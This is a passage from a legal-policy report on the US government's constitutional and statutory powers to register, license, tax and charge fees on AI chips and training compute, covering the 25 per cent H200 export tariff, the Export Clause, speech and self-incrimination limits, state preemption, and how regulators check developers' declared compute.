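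A register that rests on the commerce power is vulnerable because the Supreme Court might narrow that power. Justice Thomas, in a 2026 opinion that Hendrix quotes, says the founders understood it to cover only buying and selling goods and services across state lines. On that view, Congress could register Dunmore's sales to customers in other states but perhaps not a company's training run on its own chips. The plaintiff in *Ream* has asked the Court to overrule *Gonzales v. Raich*, a 2005 decision that let Congress ban home-grown marijuana and is one of the broadest readings of the power. The justices may not reach that question, since the government no longer defends the distilling ban on commerce grounds. Most of a chip register would probably survive even if they overruled *Raich*.

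#### Both powers

The combined draft puts the $300 tax in the tax code and the register in a separate law that BIS enforces. In the draft, Congress names both powers and says the duty to register applies whether or not any tax is due. The drafters should put the interstate-trade wording in every registration duty. If it appears in only one or two, a judge could conclude, as Hendrix did, that Congress left it out of the others on purpose.

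Hendrix also quotes the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on tariffs, in which the Court observed that Congress deals with taxing and regulating "separately and expressly" when it means to do both. Two laws with separate texts fit that description better than one law that opens with a general statement. They also avoid the confidentiality problem, because BIS would collect the register's information itself instead of asking the IRS for it.

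| If... | Tax draft | Commerce draft | Combined draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress cuts the tax to zero | Register probably falls | No tax to cut | Register stands |
| The Supreme Court narrows the commerce power | Register stands | Duties on some training runs may fall | Sales records can still rest on the tax |
| Officials want safety-test results | Hard to justify | Allowed | Allowed |
| Congress wants officials to be able to refuse a run | Doubtful after *McNutt* | Allowed | Allowed, in the commerce part |
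| Dunmore exports the chip | Weak basis | Covered | Covered, but untaxed |

The commerce draft is the simplest of the three and is probably enough. The combined draft is worth its extra length only if Congress wants the revenue anyway or seriously expects the Supreme Court to narrow the commerce power. The combined draft would also change the effect of the Byrd rule. In 2025 that rule let a simple majority remove the tax on silencers but not their registration, and the silencer register then lost its basis in court. Under the combined draft, a simple majority could still remove the tax on chips, but repealing the chip register would take 60 votes in the Senate.

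## The 25 per cent charge on chips bound for China

Congress cannot tax exports, but since August 2025 the Trump administration has sought a share of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from selling AI chips to China. It first asked for 15 per cent and later for 25 per cent, which it collects as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. No court appears to have ruled on whether either charge is lawful.

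### From a revenue share to a tariff

Nvidia designed the H20, a much slower chip than the H200, to stay within the Biden administration's limits on sales to China. The Trump administration barred it in April 2025, then lifted the ban after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. On an earnings call that August, transcribed by AlphaStreet, Nvidia said that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it. The company sold about $60 million of chips under the H20 licences, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Says White House Asked for $25M Ballroom Gift*. The government's share would have been about $9 million, and it is unclear whether Nvidia paid it.

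Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to China, and this time the government wanted 25 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) gives the date of the announcement.

The administration put the arrangement into legal form in January 2026 through two documents issued a day apart. The BIS rule made H200 licences possible, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips first. Trump's Proclamation 11,002 then imposed a 25 per cent import tariff on a narrow class of chips that includes the H200 and AMD's MI325X. It exempted chips imported for American data centres, start-ups, research, repairs, consumer products, government bodies and several other uses. Given these exemptions, the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority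 for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) found it unclear whether the tariff would apply to any chip staying in the United States.

Suppose Dunmore sells 2,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shenzhen for $60 million. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and without the rule Dunmore would ship them directly to Shenzhen. Under the rule, it flies them to an American laboratory, pays a $15 million tariff at the border, pays the laboratory for the tests and flies them back to Asia.

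Fritz (2026) argues in *The Import Tariff That Acts Like an Export Tax* that the licence, the compulsory American test and the tariff together have nearly the same economic effect as a tax on exports. He expects the administration to use the design for other goods, and names medicines and rare earths as possible targets.

### Sales, a halt and the testimony

BIS granted the first H200 licences in February 2026. By 11 May it had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, of the more than 3.4 million the two chipmakers had applied to sell, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. But Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees BIS, told Congress in July that H200 exports had been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).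 Beijing was restricting the purchases, and Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200 stock and orders. In the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia's sales of these chips to China were less than 1 per cent of its $89.0 billion data-centre revenue. A 25 per cent tariff on sales of that size would raise at most about $220 million.

Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, and 25 per cent of that is $600 million. The $600 million is only a rough guide to what the government collected. The $2.4 billion covers all of Nvidia's licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200, and Nvidia has not said how much came from the H200 alone, as Financial Express notes. Customs officers also charge the tariff on the value declared at the border, which may be lower than the final price, and they charge it when a chip arrives, which may be in an earlier quarter than the sale.

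Reuters reported, according to Financial Express, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, which makes the total harder to estimate. If those chips had all passed through American laboratories, a 25 per cent tariff at a price of $30,000 per chip would come to $4.5 billion, which is hard to reconcile with sales of $2.4 billion. Neither Nvidia nor the government seems to have published the amount of tariff actually paid.

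On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, gave no reason. Nvidia expects no such sales in the following quarter, so for now the tariff will raise almost nothing from its largest payer.

Nvidia also reported that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers. The charge therefore came out of Nvidia's profit, which was large enough to cover it, and did not restrain Chinese buyers by raising the price, contrary to the assumption in the earlier demand table. At the company's overall gross margin of 75 per cent, a $30,000 chip costs about $7,500 to supply, so Nvidia keeps about $15,000 after paying the $7,500 tariff.

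Two House committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, behind closed doors on 1 December. Huang testified that Trump opened the H200 negotiation by asking for 50 per cent, and that he himself suggested 15 per cent before accepting 25. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) quotes him from the transcript, which the committees released on 4 December. Huang also said he would comply if the government wanted the same 25 per cent on Blackwell, Nvidia's faster generation of chips. He answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' count reported in *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

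Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified the next day. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Teter had warned the company it had no legal or constitutional way to hand over profits to the government. Meeks said the administration then devised the tariff as a workaround, according to The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*. Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* reports that Meeks also said Teter had first objected over the H20.

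Meeks is a critic of the deal, and this is his summary of what Teter said. If it is accurate, it would help anyone challenging the tariff to show that the administration settled on the payment first and then looked for a legal form for it. Judges might not give this much weight. The Supreme Court refused to examine Congress's motives for the firearms tax, although it has been more willing to look past the label of a charge on exports.

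### The ban on licence fees

Under ECRA, the export-control statute, "no fee may be charged in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. So BIS could not bill Dunmore even for the $2,000 of examiner time in the earlier example.

Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that the 15 per cent share on the H20 plainly broke this rule. The payment applied to exactly the sales the licences allowed, and Trump had said that if he granted the licences, he wanted Nvidia to pay the country something.

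The government's best reply is that Congress banned only charges for handling applications. Nvidia would owe nothing if BIS refused its application, or if BIS approved it and no customer bought. The reply is stronger for the tariff, which a different statute authorises and customs officers collect. The tariff would also apply to a chip that Dunmore imported for an American use that the proclamation does not exempt.

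Opponents argue that the phrase "in connection with" is broad enough to cover the tariff. BIS will license an H200 for China only if the exporter brings it to the United States for testing, which triggers the tariff. The licensing and tariff documents also came out together to carry out one announced deal. The opponents' reading seems better, since the ban would protect exporters from very little if the government could avoid it by collecting the money at the border. But the Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the ban, so nobody can be confident how a judge would read it.

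A challenger also has to get a court to hear the argument, and Congress exempted BIS's decisions under ECRA from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies. Dong argues that judges can still step in when an agency violates a prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". That standard suits a case against the revenue share better than one against the tariff, because a lawyer would have to connect the tariff to the licence, and each step in that argument makes it easier for the government to say that any violation was not clear.

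### Adjusting imports under Section 232

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product if the commerce secretary finds that they threaten national security. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), which concerned fees on licences to import oil, the Supreme Court held that the president could do this by charging money as well as setting quotas.

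The Court made the same distinction in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on 20 February 2026, the tariff ruling that Judge Hendrix later quoted in the firearms case. It held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on which Trump had based many of his tariffs, does not authorise tariffs, and it contrasted that law with Section 232, which does. The ruling helps the government defend imposing the 25 per cent charge as a tariff, but it does not help defend the 15 per cent share, which was never a tariff and had no published regulation behind it.

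Whether the tariff adjusts imports is more doubtful. The commerce secretary found that American factories make too few chips and that the country depends on foreign ones. The tariff leaves almost all of that dependence alone, as five shipments of 1,000 H200s at $30,000 each show:

| Dunmore's shipment | Tariff |
|---|---|
| Taiwan to a data centre in Texas | None, because the use is exempt |
| Taiwan to a start-up in Ohio | None, because the use is exempt |
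| Taiwan to an American laboratory, then Shenzhen | $7.5 million |
| American factory to an American laboratory, then Shenzhen | None, because the chips are not imports |
| Taiwan directly to Germany | None, because the chips never enter the United States |

The charge applies only to chips that will be re-exported. These chips enter the United States because BIS requires it, so the government increases imports in order to tax them. The timing also looks bad for the government, because the administration had agreed the first payment arrangement four months before the secretary reported.

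The government's best argument is that the tariff encourages American production, which the secretary said the country lacks, because a company that made its China-bound chips in the United States would avoid it (fourth row of the table). The government could add that the proclamation leaves room to tax some chips imported for domestic use, and that courts have traditionally deferred to presidents on tariffs. That deference may be weaker since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves.

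The incentive exists on paper, but it seems unlikely to persuade a company to move a factory. Fritz pointed out in January that the United States had no capacity to make the H200. Nvidia would have to build that capacity for a chip two generations behind its newest. The chip would serve a market that Beijing was closing and that brought in about 2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue even in the best quarter. A court might still uphold the tariff on the ground that judges should not assess how well a president's trade policy will work. If the court did consider whether the tariff suited its purpose, the exemptions would be difficult to explain.

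### The Export Clause

The Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". It binds Congress as well as the president, so a challenge under it threatens the charge more seriously than one under either statute.

The Supreme Court has applied the clause to taxes on insuring exports as well as to taxes on the goods themselves. In *Thames & Mersey Marine Insurance Co. v. United States* (1915) it struck down a stamp tax on marine insurance policies as applied to export cargo, because insuring the voyage was an integral part of exporting. The government asked the Court to overrule that decision in *United States v. IBM* (1996), but the Court refused and held that Congress could not tax the premiums IBM paid to foreign insurers on goods it was sending abroad. The Court has, however, let Congress apply a general income tax to the whole net income of a company that earned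 most of its money from exports.

The exception for user fees comes mainly from *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998). Shippers paid a harbour-maintenance charge of 0.125 per cent of the value of their cargo, and the Court held that this was a tax on exports because the value of a cargo is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a harbour. A user fee has to match the service fairly well. In *Trafigura Trading v. United States* (2022), the Fifth Circuit applied this test to a per-barrel charge on exported crude oil that helped pay for cleaning up oil spills, and found that it was also a tax.

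The 25 per cent charge would easily fail this test. Dunmore's $15 million tariff is 7,500 times the $2,000 cost of reviewing its application. If the price of H200s halved, the tariff would halve, but officials would have as much work as before. The tariff does not cover the security test, for which the exporter pays the laboratory separately. The administration does not appear to have claimed that the tariff is a user fee.

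Defenders of the charge would say it is an import duty, to which the Export Clause does not apply. Foreign goods have always been subject to duty on arrival, even if the importer later sends them abroad. Congress has long refunded most of the duty on such goods, which would hardly be necessary if the Constitution already forbade the charge. Defenders could also cite the mismatch in the table, since American-made chips could go to China without being charged, while some chips that stay in the country might be charged.

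This argument is reasonable for ordinary imports but weaker here, because nobody would import these chips if BIS did not require it. In *Thames & Mersey*, the Court treated insurance as part of exporting even though exporters could in principle have sent their cargo uninsured, whereas Dunmore cannot lawfully send an H200 to Shenzhen without the American test. A court that looks at the charge's practical effect would probably find that it taxes exports, though no precedent deals with an import duty on goods that the government ordered into the country.

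The Export Clause may not apply to the H20 share, because those chips went from Taiwan to China without touching the United States and so may not count as articles "exported from any State". Some court decisions suggest that the clause covers only goods leaving American soil, though Dong notes that the Supreme Court has not settled the point. Routing the H200 through the United States gave the administration a tariff statute to rely on but made the Export Clause much harder to avoid.

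### Who could sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the challenged act caused and that a ruling would remedy. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest claim because they pay the tariff, but they have good reasons not to sue. If a court struck down the tariff, BIS could refuse the licences, and Nvidia would then lose the $15,000 it still makes on each $30,000 chip after paying the $7,500 tariff.

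Nvidia publicly welcomed the arrangement, and Huang told the House committees that the chance to compete in China was a big gift. Fritz suspects companies also fear retaliation in other areas. Nvidia is vulnerable because it now needs licences for Malaysia, Singapore and several other markets, and Trump has said publicly that the government might take a stake in the company.

The halt in shipments weakens this bargain a little. Nvidia has no sales under the H200 licences left to protect, so it could sue for a refund of what it has already paid. But $600 million is less than 1 per cent of its $65.3 billion net income in the October quarter, and suing would be unwise for a company that hopes to sell Blackwell chips to China one day.

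Dong lists many other possible plaintiffs. Cloud companies that rent chips to Chinese customers could lose business once those customers can buy H200s. OpenAI and Anthropic would face stronger Chinese rivals. Buyers of Nvidia's other chips might wait longer or pay more, because the H200 takes up capacity at TSMC. Huawei, which competes directly with Nvidia in China, may have the simplest case.

She also suggests that states could sue over lost tax. Most states tax a share of a company's income based on its sales in the state, so a charge that reduces Nvidia's profit also reduces their revenue. If a state taxed profits at 8 per cent and accounted for a tenth of Nvidia's sales, a $600 million tariff would cost the state $4.8 million. Nvidia's statement that it absorbed the whole tariff supports the states' case but weakens any claim by Chinese customers, who would have to show that they paid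 more, though they were never likely to sue.

These claims depend on opposite predictions of what BIS would do if it lost. OpenAI benefits only if BIS stops issuing licences once it cannot collect the money, whereas a state benefits only if BIS keeps issuing them without charge, because the state gains no tax revenue from sales that never take place. Trump's remarks support OpenAI's prediction, since he presented the payment as the price of the licences. A state would have to persuade a judge that Nvidia would have received the licences anyway.

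The November halt makes all the competitors' claims harder to win, because a plaintiff asking a court to stop something usually has to show that the harm is continuing or about to happen. OpenAI would struggle to show this while Nvidia ships nothing and excludes China from its forecasts. Its chances would improve if shipments resumed.

By March 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found only one lawsuit over the charge. Two Nvidia shareholders had sued in a Delaware state court in January for access to the company's records, arguing that ECRA forbids the payments. They did not ask the court to strike down the charge. If nobody with standing challenges it in court, the charge will remain in place until Congress or a president removes it, even if it is unlawful.

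### What a lawful version would need

If the government wants only to recover its costs, Congress would have to amend ECRA's fee ban and let BIS charge for the hours its staff spend. Dunmore's $2,000 fee should count as a user fee under *U.S. Shoe*, because it varies with the work, not with the value of the chips. At the 100 applications a year that BIS expected, it would collect $200,000, so a charge that raises thousands of times as much cannot be for the cost of processing applications.

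Congress could raise larger sums through a tax that does not depend on exporting. A tax of about 0.9 per cent on Nvidia's net income in the October quarter would have raised the same $600 million. The Court long ago accepted a general income tax on an exporter. Such a tax would also remove much of the conflict of interest described earlier, because the government would collect nearly the same amount whether or not BIS approved a particular sale to China.

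The president could try to repair the tariff without Congress by ending the exemptions, so that the 25 per cent also applied to H200s staying in the United States. The tariff would then be much easier to defend as an adjustment of imports. But a data centre in Texas buying 2,000 chips would pay up to $15 million more, and the administration presumably wrote the exemptions to avoid that. BIS would also have to let exporters test their chips in Taiwan. Otherwise chips bound for China would still enter the United States only because of the licence, and the objections based on ECRA and the Export Clause would remain.

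If the chips were tested in Taiwan, they would travel to China without passing through the United States, and the import tariff would not apply. If Congress still wanted a share of those sales, it could tax American companies' sales of foreign-made chips to China and state that ECRA's fee ban does not apply to the tax. This would give the H20 arrangement a statutory basis. The tax would survive only if the Supreme Court agreed that the Export Clause does not protect goods that never enter the United States.

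## Agency fees, free speech and self-incrimination in court

Courts can strike down a fee that an agency sets without clear authority from Congress, even if the fee has nothing to do with exports. A company challenging a registration or licensing scheme can also argue that it restrains speech, that it forces people to incriminate themselves, or that a state has no power to run it. The speech argument is the most serious of these, though it threatens controls on releasing a model much more than controls on training one.

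### When an agency's fee becomes a tax

In an earlier example, a supervisor spent $2 million on Larkfield and billed it $18 million. Depending on the statute that authorizes the fee, even a bill for exactly $2 million could be unlawful.

In 1951 Congress let federal agencies charge "fair and equitable" fees for their services. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used that law to charge cable television companies 30 cents a year for each subscriber, about half a per cent of their subscription revenue. It expected to raise $1,145,000, almost exactly what it spent regulating them. In *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court told the FCC to reconsider the fee. The Court reasoned that a fee is charged for a voluntary act, such as applying to practise medicine, and gives the payer a benefit that other people do not share. Much of the FCC's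 supervision protected the public, so the agency could not bill the companies for all of it.

In *FPC v. New England Power Co* (1974), a companion case, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to yearly charges on whole industries that the Federal Power Commission regulated. A fee can be charged only to a company that has applied for something or received a specific service. Under the 1951 law, an agency that licensed training runs could therefore charge Larkfield for examining its application, but probably not for a year of supervision it never asked for. The case for charging a registration fee is weaker still, because Larkfield gets no permission in return for filing.

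Congress can solve the problem by giving the agency explicit authority. In 1986 it ordered the Transportation Department to recover the full cost of its pipeline-safety programmes from pipeline operators. The department charged $6.41 a mile for pipelines carrying hazardous liquids. Mid-America Pipeline, which owed $53,023.52, sued, arguing that the charge was a tax and that Congress had improperly delegated its taxing power. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co* (1989), holding that the ordinary rules on delegation apply to fees and taxes alike. Congress had made its intention clear, specified who would pay and what the money was for, and limited the department to three measures of pipeline use. It had also capped total collections at 105 per cent of the programmes' yearly appropriation.

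In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, the financing of a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Carriers pay into the fund a share of their revenue, which the FCC set at 25.2 per cent for early 2022, and the statute requires only that the contributions be "sufficient". A consumer group had asked for a stricter rule, under which any law that raises revenue would need a numerical rate or cap. The majority read "sufficient" as both a minimum and a maximum, since the law also defines what the fund may pay for. Justice Kagan called the distinction between taxes and fees "a morass" and pointed out that a law letting the FCC collect any sum up to $5 trillion could pass a numerical test.

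So the objection is strong against an agency that relies on a general fee statute and weak against one with explicit instructions. Congress could tell the agency to collect enough each year to run the compute register, charge each developer in proportion to its training compute, and cap total fees at 105 per cent of the agency's appropriation. If the appropriation were $10 million and Larkfield accounted for 3.4 per cent of the registered compute, as in the earlier example, it would owe at most $357,000. The cap is not strictly necessary after 2025, but three justices wanted one and it is easy to add.

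The drafter also needs to keep private bodies in a subordinate role. The Court allowed a private company to calculate the telephone fund's expenses because the FCC reviews the figures and makes the final decision. It contrasted this with a 1936 case in which Congress had let some coal producers set rules for the others. By that reasoning, Congress could let independent assessors recommend refusing Larkfield's licence, but it could not let a consortium of Larkfield's rivals make the decision.

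A power to regulate is not enough to support a charge. In *Learning Resources*, the 2026 tariff ruling, the justices noted that the government could not identify any statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. Dong cites *National Cable* against the 15 per cent share of H20 sales, because the president presented it as money for the country, not as payment for BIS's work. She adds that the export-control statute does not stop courts from hearing constitutional claims. A challenger could therefore raise this argument without first showing that BIS had broken a "clear and mandatory" prohibition.

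These limits on Congress do not bind state legislatures, but under New York's constitution a law that delegates taxing power must specify the type of tax. If a court treated the state's registration charge as a tax, the undefined phrase "pro rata shares" would be easy to challenge. The legislature could remove the doubt by defining the shares.

### How Canada and the EU draw the line

The Canadian constitution requires tax bills to start in the House of Commons, so Canadian courts also have to separate taxes from other charges. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Renvois : Loi sur la tarification de la pollution* (2021), Ontario argued that the national carbon price was a tax because the government did not have to spend the revenue on fighting climate change. The majority held that it was a regulatory charge. A charge meant to change behaviour, like a deposit on bottles, need not match the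 scheme's cost or fund the scheme, because the charge itself regulates. The judges warned that a government could not disguise a tax this way, and said courts must look for the charge's primary purpose. Administrative Law Matters' *Taxes and Charges* says the ruling leaves open how close the link between charge and scheme must be.

A charge high enough to discourage large training runs would probably count as regulation in Canada, but the American justices in *National Cable* described a heavy charge meant to discourage an activity as being in the nature of a tax. The 25 per cent charge on the H200 would be harder to defend as regulation under the Canadian test. Dong quotes Trump as saying that the United States was getting 25 per cent of the chips' dollar value, so the government would struggle to show that the charge was mainly meant to change what companies did.

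From 2012 the EU required airlines to hand over allowances matching the emissions of every flight into or out of its airports. American carriers objected that an air-transport treaty exempted their fuel from taxes, duties, fees and charges. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2011) found that the scheme imposed none of these, even though governments auctioned 15 per cent of the allowances. The scheme did not aim to raise revenue, and no law fixed an amount per tonne of fuel in advance. An airline's cost depended on how many free allowances it received and on the market price of any others it needed, and an airline with spare allowances could even make a profit.

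A legislature could build a similar scheme for training compute. Suppose each allowance covers 10²⁴ FLOP and Larkfield receives 150 free. Its run of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs 170, so it buys 20 more at $50,000 each, for $1 million. If it cut the run to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it could sell 30 for $1.5 million. This could matter in the EU, where a tax on compute would need every member state's consent. But the ruling offers only an analogy, because it interpreted an air transport treaty rather than the EU's power to legislate for its internal market. The analogy would weaken if the EU auctioned most of the allowances and kept the money.

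The same ruling helps governments that want to regulate models trained abroad. The airlines complained that the EU was counting emissions over the Atlantic and over American territory. The judges ruled that the EU could set conditions for using its airports, even if those conditions took account of what happened elsewhere. By the same logic, the EU could count all the operations of a training run in Texas if the developer chose to sell the model in Europe.

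### Does a licence for a model restrain speech?

Under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require permission before someone may speak. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a controlled export and required a licence to post it on the internet.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a student at Berkeley and wanted to publish it. According to the May 1999 opinion of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, a district court ruled in 1996 that the program's source code, the version that programmers write and read, was protected speech and that the licensing rules were an invalid prior restraint. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed, with one judge dissenting. According to the Reporters Committee for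 Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, Judge Fletcher compared cryptographers' source code to mathematicians' equations. She distinguished it from code that only machines read. She wrote that a licensing system for speech may delay it only for a short, fixed period and must allow a speedy appeal in which the censor has to justify the restriction.

In its *Petition for Panel Hearing and Rehearing En Banc*, the U.S. Department of Justice denied that the government's controls were an unconstitutional prior restraint on their face. The full U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the judges sent the case back to the district court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation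 Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. A judge dismissed what remained of it in 2003.

The surviving decision is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), from the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. The judges agreed that source code is protected speech, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. But they held that courts must also consider what the code does when it runs. They pointed to intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule stands if it serves an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than it needs to. Both courts treated code as speech, but under the Bernstein panel's approach a slow or open-ended licence fails whatever its purpose, while under *Junger* the government can win by showing that it is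 regulating what the code does.

#### Training a model and publishing it

Neither case helps Larkfield much against a training licence requirement. The company would be running arithmetic on 50,000 chips in private, and the threshold would depend on the number of operations, not on the model's output. Larkfield could reply that the model will eventually produce text, and that choosing how it answers is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's. That argument has had little success so far. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Even if output is speech, governments may regulate the machinery that produces it, just as they apply fire regulations to printing works.

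The objection becomes serious when a developer wants to publish a model's parameters for anyone to download. Publishing information is the kind of act the First Amendment protects most strongly. The government would reply that Fletcher's reasoning covered text for human readers, whereas someone reading one parameter a second would need almost 13,000 years to get through Llama 3.1 405B. But researchers do learn from published parameters by running and dissecting them, and *Junger* protected a means of communicating that few people understand. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, as the Second Circuit did in 2001 when it let a judge bar a website from posting a program that broke DVD copy protection.

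Even under that test, the reason for refusing a licence matters. Officials who block a model because it can break into hospital networks are regulating what a tool does. If they block one because it gives instructions for growing a pathogen, a judge could say they object to what it communicates, and might demand a much stronger justification. A licensing rule that let officials refuse a model because they disliked its political answers would almost certainly fail in court.

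The Biden administration avoided most of this conflict in 2025 by leaving published parameters out of the export controls in its AI Diffusion Rule. That choice is safe in court but gives up control over the models that are hardest to recall. A legislature that wants to cover them should set a short deadline and make the government go to court to block a release, so that officials carry the burden of proof. Of the current proposals, Anthropic's draft bill, under which only a federal judge could suspend a model, comes closest to this. The government would act more slowly, but its legal position would be much stronger.

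Registers raise a milder version of the problem because they compel companies to speak. Courts readily accept duties to report plain facts. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social-media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation, because it forced them to give opinions on contested subjects. Larkfield's FLOP total is a plain fact, but its published assessment of catastrophic risk is partly an opinion. A drafter can reduce the legal risk by having companies file assessments confidentially with the regulator.

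### Does registering amount to a confession?

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government cannot force people to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. The Supreme Court used the amendment to undermine two federal registers on the same day in January 1968.

James Marchetti had failed to register as a bookmaker and pay the gambling tax that the Court had upheld in *Kahriger*. Nearly every state banned gambling, and federal law gave prosecutors access to the list of registrants. In *Marchetti v. United States*, the Court held that the government could not punish people for refusing to register if they invoked the privilege against self-incrimination. *Haynes v. United States* concerned a man with an unregistered sawn-off shotgun. The National Firearms Act required owners to register such a weapon only if they had not acquired it through the Act's own procedures, so registering meant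 admitting to a crime. The Court left the register in place but gave people like Haynes a complete defence.

Congress fixed the firearms register within the year. It moved the duty to file from the person holding the weapon to the maker, importer or seller. It also barred prosecutors from using a filing as evidence that the filer had committed an earlier or simultaneous offence, and gave existing owners a one-month amnesty to register. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about hand grenades, the Court upheld the revised system.

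Self-incrimination is the weakest objection to a compute register, because corporations have no privilege against it. The Court confirmed in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that even an employee who fears prosecution must hand over the company's records, though prosecutors may not tell a jury that the employee produced them. Larkfield and Dunmore would therefore have to file. Training a model is also legal, so registering a run doesn't admit a crime, as registering as a bookmaker could in 1968.

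The privilege could still protect an individual dealer. If Congress required anyone holding an advanced chip with no sale record to declare it, a man with 16 smuggled H100s in his garage would be in Haynes's position, as would almost everyone else the rule covered. Congress could fix this as it did in 1968, by requiring sellers to file each sale, offering an amnesty for existing chips and limiting how filings can be used against the individuals who make them. Customs investigators would then have to prove smuggling from other evidence. That drawback is justified only for individuals, so the law should not extend the protection to companies.

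### State schemes beside federal law

Federal law overrides state law when Congress expressly says so, when federal rules leave no room for state ones, when a company cannot obey both, or when the state rule obstructs the federal one. Congress has passed no law that displaces the frontier AI statutes of California, New York and Illinois. It came closest in 2025, when the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

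President Trump then turned to an executive order, which in December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told officials to draft legislation overriding those laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a federal statute or the Constitution already overrides it. The order also excluded state laws on AI compute and data-centre infrastructure from the planned legislation. New York could argue that this exemption covers a register of training runs, though the exemption seems to have been written for buildings and power supply.

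Without a federal statute, a challenger's best argument is that the Constitution limits how far a state may burden trade with other states. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the pigs came from farms in other states. A state may therefore set conditions for models sold within its borders if it treats local and outside companies alike. A register puts little burden on Larkfield and easily meets that standard. A licence to train is more open to challenge, because one state's refusal could keep a model from the whole country. A state would be safer requiring a licence to offer the model to its own residents.

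States have much less room to regulate chip exports. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies doing business with Burma, because it interfered with sanctions Congress had left to the president. A state licence for chip sales to China would probably fail for the same reason, and the Constitution separately forbids states to tax exports.

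If Congress created a federal training licence, it could displace state schemes even if the law never mentioned them. Nuclear power is the most likely model. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but it let California halt new plants for economic reasons. A federal AI licence based on safety could similarly displace state safety rules while leaving states free to regulate data centres' land and electricity. Congress can settle the matter in advance by stating in the law which state duties survive. States can also prepare for a federal law, as California did by allowing its officials to accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own.

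## Checking what developers declare

The registers, licences and compute charges described so far all depend on a number that the developer supplies. An authority needs ways to check that number and to learn of undeclared runs. Checking is easier, because officials already know whose records to ask for.

### Testing a declared figure

Officials can draw on four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it shows | What it misses |
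|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours billed | Cloud company | How many chips the developer rented, and for how long | How hard the chips worked, and on what |
| Power drawn | Data-centre operator, electricity supplier | Whether the chips were running | Which job used the electricity |
| Training logs | Developer | The progress of the run | Anything the developer altered or left out |
| Model size and data volume | Developer | An estimate that doesn't depend on hardware | Repeated passes over the same data |

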